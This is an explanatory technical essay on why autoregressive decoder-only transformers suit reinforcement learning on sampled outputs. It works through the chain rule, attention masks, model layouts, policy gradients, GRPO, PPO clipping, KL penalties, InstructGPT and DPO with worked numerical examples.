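# Why autoregressive decoders suit reinforcement learning on sampled outputs

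## Language model layouts, sampling and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on sampled outputs, a language model writes an answer to a prompt, a scoring rule gives the answer a number, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Since 2022 developers have used this method in the last phase of training for most well-known chat assistants. Those assistants also tend to use the same internal design, the decoder-only transformer. *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook the *RLHF Book*, gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. But "decoder-only" covers several separate properties, and it isn't obvious that reinforcement learning needs all of them.

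### Tokens, sampling and the chain rule

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The software appends the drawn token to the text, runs the model on the result, and repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the output. Lambert calls this step-by-step completion autoregressive in his introductory course lecture, *Lecture 1*. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can lead to many answers, some better than others.

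Write x for the prompt and y for an output of T tokens. The probability of the whole output is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. An autoregressive model is special because it computes exactly the factors on the right-hand side, one per step, as it generates the sequence.

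Suppose a model is prompted to translate "That is good." into German and outputs "Das ist gut" as three tokens. If it gave "Das" a probability of 0.5, "ist" after "Das" 0.8, and "gut" after "Das ist" 0.25, the product is 0.1, so about one sample in ten will begin with these three words. In practice, engineers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Here, −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39 sum to about −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1. Engineers use logarithms partly because the product can become too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to hold. A thousand tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of around 10 to the power of −97, but a log-probability of about −223.

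### Attention and the causal mask

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. It consists of layers stacked on top of each other, and at every layer each position in the text holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there in its context. Positions exchange information through attention: the new vector at position i is a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it may use,

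$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

where x and y now stand for the vectors entering and leaving the attention step. The network computes a score for each pair of positions, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

A mask forces some of these weights to zero. The causal mask does so whenever j is greater than i, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns them into weights of zero.

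During training, the network is given the complete text. Without a mask, a network trained to predict the fourth token could copy it from the input. With the mask, the prediction at every position depends only on earlier tokens, so a single pass over a text yields next-token predictions for all positions at once. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) say next-token training is so efficient because every token contributes to the training signal in parallel.

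The mask also reduces computation when the model generates text. Later tokens can't change the intermediate results at earlier positions, so the software can store those results and process only the newest token. The stored results take up memory, though, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes this as moving the bottleneck from computation to memory.

### Four layouts

Text transformers differ in which positions can attend to which others and in the order in which they generate output. The translation prompt illustrates these differences well.

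A decoder-only model processes the instruction, the English sentence and the German output as one sequence, using a single stack of layers with a causal mask. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 models, uses this translation to explain a drawback. The mask also applies to the prompt, so the vector for "That" cannot reflect the word "good". This limit is unnecessary because the whole English sentence is available before the model writes any German.

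An encoder–decoder model, the transformer's original form, has two stacks. In English-to-German translation, the encoder processes the English sentence without a mask, so every word can attend to every other. The decoder then writes the German autoregressively, with a causal mask over its own output, and uses additional cross-attention layers to attend to the encoder's output. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, count three attention modules (input to input, output to output, output to input), where a decoder-only model has one. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) adds that the decoder attends only to the encoder's top layer, whereas output positions in a decoder-only model attend to the prompt's representations at each corresponding layer.

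The prefix model is a compromise that keeps the single stack but removes the causal mask from the prompt. Each English word can attend to all the others, while the model still generates the German one token at a time under a causal mask. Wang and colleagues call it a non-causal decoder and note that few developers had adopted it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* compares it to an encoder–decoder whose two halves share weights.

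Masked diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order. In training, the software picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token independently with that probability, and the network learns to restore the hidden tokens. To write, the model starts from a row of masked positions. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how one such model, LLaDA, predicts all of them simultaneously with a transformer that has no causal mask. LLaDA and its image-reading successor then mask the least confident predictions again and repeat the step, according to *LLaDA-V* (2025), so "gut" may well be settled before "Das". LLaDA's training uses a bound on the log-likelihood rather than the exact value, as the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains, and that matters later for reinforcement learning.

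| Layout | What prompt positions can use | What output positions can use | Order of output | Stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Earlier prompt tokens | Prompt and earlier output | Left to right, one token at a time | One |
| Encoder–decoder | Whole prompt | Prompt and earlier output | Left to right, one token at a time | Two |
| Prefix | Whole prompt | Prompt and earlier output | Left to right, one token at a time | One |
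| Masked diffusion | Whole sequence, with gaps | Whole sequence, with gaps | No fixed order, often several tokens per step | One |

The freedom to choose the order in which tokens are filled in can matter a great deal. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, on Sudoku puzzles, a better choice of which cells to fill first raises a pretrained masked model's accuracy from under 7% to about 90%. Sudoku suits this approach because some cells are easier than others at any given moment, and the same survey says that the effect depends on the task. Hybrid models write blocks from left to right but fill in each block by diffusion. *T$^\star$* (2026) treats the block size as adjustable. Small blocks bring the model close to autoregressive writing, and large ones allow more tokens per step.

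### Post-training

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of existing text, adjusting its weights to raise the log-probability of each next token. The pretrained model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn such a model into a usable assistant.

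Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a single score. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. The RLHF Book treats OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the standard recipe, with roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

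Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reward model when a program can check the result. Verifiable-reward training scores an output by, for example, comparing its final answer with the known solution or running unit tests on its code. Lambert and his colleagues introduced the name in their work on the Tülu 3 models in late 2024.

The terms used here come from the older field of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. The RLHF Book illustrates them with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the full record of one run.

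For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is then the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token. A trajectory is one complete sampled sequence, from the prompt to the end of the output, and the act of sampling trajectories for training is called a rollout. In the thermostat's case physics decides what state follows an action. With text, the next state is just the old text with one more token on the end, so the probability of a trajectory, given its prompt, is the chain-rule product from above. (If the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, the returned text also joins the trajectory, but the policy did not choose those tokens.)

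Many implementations simplify further and treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward. This doesn't change the answer's probability, which by the chain rule is the product of the probabilities of each token given the text before it.

### Copying a text and learning from samples

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can train the same model on the same prompts, but they update it differently. Suppose the reference translation is "Das ist gut". Fine-tuning raises the probability of each of its three tokens. Since the probabilities at any position sum to one, raising "gut" takes probability away from alternatives such as "schön", which a reader might have liked just as well. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own output, with no reference text to match. If the model writes "Das ist schön", a high score makes that answer more probable and a low score makes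 it less probable. The RLHF Book describes fine-tuning as updating per token and reinforcement learning as updating at the level of the whole response, and notes that only reinforcement learning shows a model what to avoid.

A second difference is the text that precedes each prediction. When a model learns by copying, it always continues from words that somebody else chose. Sampled training gives it practice at continuing from its own words, including its mistakes, as it does in use.

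A drawback of reinforcement learning on sampled outputs is that a model can learn only from answers it produces. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, a few dozen samples will almost never contain it, so there will be nothing to reward. Fine-tuning can teach that answer directly by training on it. This is a good part of why developers start reinforcement learning from a model that is already competent.

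Samples are on-policy if they come from the current policy and off-policy otherwise. According to the RLHF Book, people who work on preference training also use "on-policy" for text from an earlier version of the same model, such as the checkpoint before preference training began. The strict sense matters for the mathematics, because an estimate of how to improve a policy from its own samples assumes that the current policy produced them.

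### What "decoder-only" bundles together

A decoder-only model generates its output autoregressively, one token at a time. It applies a causal mask to the whole sequence, including the prompt, and runs prompt and output through one stack of weights. Other layouts have only some of these properties. An encoder–decoder shares only the autoregressive output. A prefix model shares the autoregressive output and the single stack, but does not apply a causal mask within the prompt. LLaDA shares only the single stack.

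Experiments have also varied the mask and the sharing of weights separately, with very different effects. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* compared a decoder-only model with a prefix model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. Both were trained to restore deleted spans of text, and they differed only in how they treated the prompt. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the decoder-only model scored 74.7 and the prefix model 81.8. Making an encoder and a decoder share their weights halved the parameters but lowered the score only from 83.3 to 82.8. These models were small by today's standards and were fine-tuned on labelled tasks without reinforcement learning, so the scores don't show which layout suits reinforcement learning.

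A decoder-only model's causal mask can be changed after pretraining. Wang and colleagues switched the mask of a pretrained decoder-only model to turn it into a prefix model, then continued training with a masked-token objective. The model learned the new objective 3.3 times faster than a model trained from scratch.

Autoregressive generation does not strictly require a causal mask either. A model could let all the tokens written so far attend to each other, recompute the whole network after every new token, and still draw each token from a distribution that depends only on the past. The chain rule would still hold. But the model would lose single-pass training and the reuse of stored intermediate results, which would make it far slower at the scale of modern training.

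Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs has to draw answers from the policy, score them, and work out how to make a given answer more or less probable. The scoring doesn't depend on the layout, since a reward model or a unit test needs only the finished text. The other two steps depend on how the model produces text and whether the probability of that text can be computed. They may need only the token-by-token output that decoder-only models share with encoder–decoders and prefix models, or they may also need the causal mask and the single stack.

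## How a sampled answer becomes a training signal

A reinforcement learning update takes five steps. The software samples one or more answers to a prompt, scores them, computes the log-probability of every token in them, multiplies each log-probability by a measure of how good the answer was, and changes the model's parameters to raise the sum of the results. In the earlier translation example, the model sampled "Das ist gut", giving its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, and the scoring rule returned a reward of 1, which the remaining steps use to update billions of parameters.

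### The policy gradient

Write R(x, y) for the reward and π with the subscript θ for the policy with weights θ. Training should raise the average reward over everything the model might write:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are already about 10 to the power of 14 outputs of three tokens. The gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest, therefore has to come from samples. Differentiating the sum gives terms of the form ∇π times R, which don't form an average over samples because the probability π no longer multiplies each term. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so π ∇log π can replace ∇π:

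$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a batch of samples can estimate it. Ronald Williams published this method as REINFORCE in 1992, and the RLHF Book derives today's algorithms from it.

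The reward enters the formula as a plain number, so it can come from a unit test or a human judgement, even though neither has a derivative. The weights appear only inside the log-probability, so if a model could write text but not supply the log-probability of that text, the software would have nothing to differentiate. For an autoregressive model, the chain rule of probability turns that log-probability into a sum with one term per token.

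At each position, the network produces one raw score for each vocabulary entry just before the softmax. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other token's score, it is the negative of that token's probability. A reward of 1 therefore raises the score of "Das" in proportion to 0.5, "ist" to 0.2 and "gut" to 0.75. If "schön" had a probability of 0.2 in the third position, its score falls in proportion to 0.2. The score of a sampled token barely changes if the model was already sure of that token.

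The same derivation shows that only the tokens the model wrote belong in the sum. Suppose the model queries a dictionary, receives an entry and then writes its translation. The log-probability of this trajectory has terms for the prompt, the model's tokens and the dictionary's entry. The prompt came from a dataset and the entry from the dictionary, so neither probability depends on θ and both derivatives are zero.

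The network computes a probability for every token in the sequence, including those the policy did not write. If the loss (the quantity that training minimises) included the dictionary entry, the update would teach the model to predict dictionary entries, or to avoid predicting them whenever the final answer was poor. Engineers prevent this with a loss mask, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by 1 if the policy wrote the token and by 0 otherwise. The loss mask is separate from the causal mask, so the model can still attend to the prompt and the dictionary entry.

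### Sampling in sequence, scoring in parallel

Sampling an answer of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 sequential steps. Scoring the finished answer is much faster because the causal mask lets the model compute all 4,000 log-probabilities in one forward pass, as in pretraining. Their sum is the answer's log-likelihood. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of policy gradients on autoregressive models to this simple, tractable log-likelihood. Masked diffusion models can't compute it as such a sum and usually rely on an evidence lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability.

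The model already computed these probabilities while sampling, so the extra pass may look redundant. But the update needs derivatives as well as values, and it needs them under the current weights, which change after every step. (In practice separate programs do the sampling and the training, and their numbers don't quite agree, which causes trouble of its own.)

A decoder-only model writes one token at a time, so it produces each of the probabilities that the chain rule multiplies. The causal mask over the output lets the software compute them all in one pass. Without that mask, the software would have to run each of the 4,000 prefixes separately. The prompt needs no causal mask for this, because every prompt token comes before every output token. The formula also does not require the same weights to process the prompt and the output.

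### From rewards to advantages

REINFORCE works with raw rewards, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose a reward model gives a good translation 8 points and a poor one 7. Both scores are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of both translations. Only the small difference between the two pushes favours the better translation, and it takes many samples for that difference to show.

The cure is to subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the reward that one would expect for this prompt. The difference is the advantage. With a baseline of 7.5 the good translation has an advantage of +0.5 and the poor one −0.5, so the update pushes them in opposite directions. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

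$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This holds only if b doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics and later used in training DeepSeek-R1, takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of G answers, and the software standardises their rewards. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives the formula as

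$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 (dividing by four rather than three). The advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for the correct answers and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for the wrong ones. If all four answers had been correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the prompt would contribute nothing.

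Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the rule about baselines because it includes each answer's own reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards. In the example, a correct answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of +2/3, while a wrong one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give ±1/2. The RLHF Book shows that RLOO advantages are always larger in magnitude by a factor of G/(G − 1), which is 4/3 here, and a change in the learning rate can compensate for this.

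The division by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much prompts count relative to each other. In a group of eight answers with four correct, the absolute advantages add up to 8 with the division and 4 without it. With only one correct, they add up to about 5.3 with it and 1.75 without it. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. The RLHF Book notes that this also reduces the weight of hard prompts on which one lucky sample succeeds, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

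### Reusing samples: ratios and clipping

Because sampling is slow, developers often take several update steps on the same batch, commonly between one and four according to the RLHF Book. After the first step, the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the samples. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

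Suppose one update moves the probabilities of "Das", "ist" and "gut" from 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to 0.55, 0.8 and 0.30. Not every token in a rewarded answer has to become more probable, because the batch also contains other answers. The token ratios are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. The probability of the whole output rises from 0.1 to 0.132, so the sequence ratio is 1.32, the product of the token ratios. In practice, the software computes these ratios by subtracting old log-probabilities from new ones and exponentiating the result.

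Large ratios are dangerous, because the batch says little about a policy that has moved far from the one that produced it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by capping the benefit from moving. Their method, PPO, maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big( \rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1 - \epsilon,\ 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t \big)$$

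where ρ is the token's ratio, A its advantage, and clip forces the ratio into the given range. With ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If "Das ist gut" has an advantage of +1, its tokens contribute 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, and "gut" has just reached the cap. Suppose a further step took it to 0.32. Its ratio would be 1.28, the clipped term would stay at 1.2, and the gradient from this token would be zero. The probability could still drift upwards, since all tokens share the same weights, but the objective would no longer reward the rise.

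When the advantage is negative, clipping takes effect only after the token's ratio has fallen below 0.8. At a ratio of 1.28 and an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −1.28 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the update still pushes the token's probability down, which is the right correction for a bad token that has become more likely.

Schulman and colleagues compared these choices on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very bad result on one task. The policies were small networks trained from scratch, which makes them very different from a pretrained language model.

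When clipping is applied to single tokens, its upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio above 1.11, so it always stays under the limit of 1.2. A token that rises from 0.010 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3, so it stops contributing to the update. A rare token can start a new and better line of reasoning, and the RLHF Book describes how clipping can keep a model from learning such tokens. The DAPO algorithm raises only the upper limit, partly to keep the policy's outputs varied.

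Other methods compute one ratio for the whole answer, because the reward is for the whole answer. In the example, the sequence ratio of 1.32 lies outside the range, although every token ratio lies inside it. The problem gets much worse with length. If each of a thousand tokens becomes 1% more likely, the sequence ratio is about 21,000. Using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, about 1.10 in the earlier example, removes the dependence on length.

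### The KL penalty

Clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch. After a thousand batches the policy may have moved a long way in small steps. RLHF therefore often adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

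$$R_{\text{total}} = R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the updated policy samples "Das ist gut" again in the next round, and the reference model still gives it the original probability of 0.1. The logarithm of 0.132/0.1 is 0.278. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.028, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.972. Since the logarithm is a sum over tokens, the software can penalize each token separately. "Das" accounts for 0.095 of the 0.278, "ist" for 0 and "gut" for 0.182.

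The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people like, and a policy that strays far enough will produce answers that score well but read badly. The RLHF Book reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off. One reason is probably that the checking program in verifiable-reward training is harder to exploit this way than a reward model.

### Four networks from one pretrained model

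The first applications of PPO to language models used four networks at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model for the KL penalty, and a value model. The value model supplies the baseline by predicting the reward still to come after each prefix of an answer.

All four can start from the same pretrained model. A language model's last layer turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Developers can replace this layer with one that outputs a single number (called a value head when it predicts future reward) and leave the rest of the network as it is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way.

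| Network | Output | During reinforcement learning | Starting point in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each next token | Changes | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| Reference model | A probability for each next token | Frozen | The same fine-tuned model |
| Reward model | One number per finished answer | Frozen | A fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced |
| Value model | One number per prefix | Changes | The reward model |

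The causal mask makes a decoder easy to reuse as a reward model or a value model. Only the last position can use the entire text, so the reward model's score comes from there. Each earlier position can use only the text up to that point, which is what a value estimate requires.

The value estimate must not depend on later tokens. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if it's independent of the token being scored, so the baseline for "gut" may use the prompt and "Das ist" but not "gut" or anything after it. The software therefore reads the baseline from the position before "gut". A bidirectional network that processed the whole answer could learn to predict the reward exactly, giving 1 at every position of a good answer and 0 at every position of a bad one. Reward minus baseline would then be zero everywhere, and the policy would stop learning. A bidirectional value model could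 avoid this by processing each prefix separately, but a causal one covers all prefixes in a single pass.

Storing four copies of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 56 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, not counting gradients. GRPO needs no value model because it computes the baseline from the group's rewards. Verifiable-reward training replaces the reward model with a program, and training without a KL penalty needs no reference model. A developer who combines all three needs only the policy network.

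### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a decoder-only model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. For each pair, the reward model learned to give the preferred answer the higher score by minimising

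$$-\log \sigma\big( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \big)$$

where the subscripts w and l mark the winner and the loser, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At first the team shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted after one pass over the data. Putting all comparisons for a prompt into the same batch element solved this. The team used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training a 175-billion one could be unstable, which also made it less suitable as a value model.

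Ouyang and colleagues then trained the policy using PPO, with a KL penalty on each token. The models got better at following instructions but worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers reduced these declines by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text.

The main result was that human evaluators preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of cases (±3 points), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

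These numbers measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning alone already beat GPT-3, and reinforcement learning improved the results further. Most of the evaluators were contractors whose preferences were used to train the reward model, but a separate group that had produced no training data ranked the models similarly. Every model used GPT-3's architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how an encoder–decoder would have performed.

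### Preference training without rollouts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons but skips both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(R/β). Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

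In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. The log-ratios can then stand in for the rewards in the loss that InstructGPT's reward model used:

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Suppose a reader preferred "Das ist gut" to "Das ist schön". The probability of the preferred answer rises from 0.1 to 0.132, as before. If the probability of the token "schön" falls from 0.2 to 0.18, the probability of the rejected answer falls from 0.08 to 0.0792. The log-ratios are +0.278 for the preferred answer and −0.010 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 at the start to 0.679.

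DPO therefore needs the same log-probabilities of finished texts as PPO and GRPO, and it benefits just as much from getting them in one pass. It doesn't need fresh samples, so the two answers may be months old and may come from another model. But because training never samples from the current policy, a bad habit that appears in neither answer can go uncorrected.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

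GRPO and RLOO give every token of an answer the same advantage. This hardly matters for a three-token answer, but a solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about all of them. Suppose a solution is correct for 3,000 tokens, then drops a minus sign and ends with the wrong result. If its advantage is −1, the update makes the 3,000 correct tokens less likely along with the mistake.

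Applying the whole answer's reward to every token works on average. A useful step appears more often in answers that succeed than in answers that fail, so over many samples training makes that step more likely. But the signal from any one answer is noisy. In a 4,000-token answer with one decisive token, the other 3,999 each add a roughly random push. If these pushes are similar in size and uncorrelated, they add up to about 63 times the push on a single token (the square root of 4,000), and averaging out that noise requires more samples.

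Many implementations also divide an answer's contribution by its length. In an example from the RLHF Book, each token in a four-token answer gets a weight of 0.25, while each token in a seven-token answer gets 0.14. Long wrong answers therefore get a smaller correction per token than short wrong ones.

Giving every token in an answer the same advantage also causes a problem with PPO's clipping. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that this clipping rule made sense for advantages estimated token by token. PPO doesn't cap the ratio of a token with a negative advantage, so a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5 contributes a term of −5. In GRPO every token of a failed answer has a negative advantage, even the good ones, so a few tokens with high ratios can dominate the update and suppress useful steps. Adding the missing cap improved both average accuracy and the variety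 of solutions in experiments on mathematics with Qwen3 models, though every token in an answer still gets the same advantage.

A value model can do so. If the reward comes only at the end, a token's effect is the change in the value estimate when that token joins the text:

$$\delta_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

For the last token, the actual reward replaces the value model's prediction after the token. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 before the answer begins, after "Das" and after "Das ist". The answer then ends in "gut" and receives a reward of 1. The differences for the three tokens are 0, 0 and 0.4, so all the credit goes to "gut".

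PPO usually blends these differences with later ones, using generalised advantage estimation. Each token's advantage is its own difference, plus λ times the next, plus λ² times the one after, and so on. With λ = 0 the advantages are 0, 0 and 0.4. With λ = 0.95 they become 0.36, 0.38 and 0.4, and with λ = 1 all three are 0.4. So a value model localises credit only when λ is low, which makes the advantages rely more on the model's predictions. Even at 0.95, a difference 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so in long answers the advantages depend almost entirely on how good those predictions are. The RLHF Book says research hasn't yet established best practices for training value functions on top of language models, and lists avoiding that problem as one of GRPO's attractions.

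Step-level rewards instead come from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, for instance as correct, neutral or incorrect. GRPO's version standardises the step scores and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have standardised scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, tokens in the first step get +0.5, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third +0.5, so only the bad second step is penalised. But this method needs judgements of individual steps, and the process reward model is one more learned model that the policy can exploit.

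The third approach needs no extra model. An autoregressive policy can resume from any prefix of an answer, so the software can estimate the value at that point by sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards. If 6 of 8 continuations sampled before a step succeed, but only 2 of 8 sampled after it do, the estimated value drops from 0.75 to 0.25 and the step gets an advantage of −0.5. With only eight continuations at each point, the standard error of that difference is about 0.22, so smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from noise. The bigger obstacle is the amount of sampling required. Checking 20 points with 8 continuations each takes 160 extra samples. If these average half the length of a full answer, judging one answer requires generating as much text as 80 complete answers. Using the same compute on 80 more prompts may well teach the model more.

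### Which parts of the GRPO loss matter

GRPO combines group advantages, clipped ratios, and a KL penalty. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) retrained small models with different parts of this loss removed. They used 1,800 school-level mathematics problems with eight samples per problem, and gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The table shows average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 models.

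| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction tuning | 19.8 | 32.8 |
| Full GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| GRPO without ratios and clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| GRPO with negative advantages set to zero | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best sample per prompt | 8.7 | 36.0 |
| Raw rewards, no group advantage | 22.6 | 30.9 |

Removing the ratios and clipping did not hurt performance. The simplified method, REINFORCE with group advantages and a KL penalty, won 17 of 27 comparisons with full GRPO across nine benchmarks and three models, lost nine and tied one. If each method were equally likely to win, the simplified one would do at least this well about one time in twelve, so the results support the claim that it is no worse than GRPO more firmly than the claim that it is better.

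When Carrino and colleagues removed negative feedback, either by setting negative advantages to zero or by training only on the best sample, the smaller model collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps. Training on raw rewards took the larger model below its starting score. They count the need for advantages as a separate finding, but their rewards were never negative, so training on raw rewards could never directly make an answer less likely either. The lack of negative feedback may therefore explain all three failures. The effect isn't uniform, since the five training methods ended up within about a point of each other on the third model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters.

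The experiment is small, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, answers of at most 512 tokens, and only about a tenth of the weights trained. The finding about clipping is also limited, because the simplified method assumes that the current policy generated the samples. Every ratio is then 1, so there is nothing to clip. Systems that take several steps per batch, or keep sampling from an older copy of the policy while training continues, can't rely on this assumption and still need the ratios.

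## Long chains of thought and verifiable rewards

A single reward carries very little information about any one token of a 4,000-token response. Yet the best-known results of training with verifiable rewards come from models that write thousands of tokens, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought lets a transformer compute more steps in sequence than its layers alone allow.

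### Written tokens as extra steps

In a model with 60 layers, the computation at a single position is 60 layers deep, however hard the question is. But each sampled token enters the first layer at the next position, where another 60 layers can build on it. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore permits a chain of up to 60,000 layer computations, each depending on the one before.

Written tokens matter even though attention also carries hidden information forward, because each layer takes its inputs from the layer directly below. Layer 20's output at one position can feed into layer 21 at a later position, but never into layer 20 or anything lower. A result that travels through attention alone therefore moves up at least one layer each time the model builds on it, and in a 60-layer model it reaches the top after at most 60 steps. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but doesn't lengthen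 this chain.

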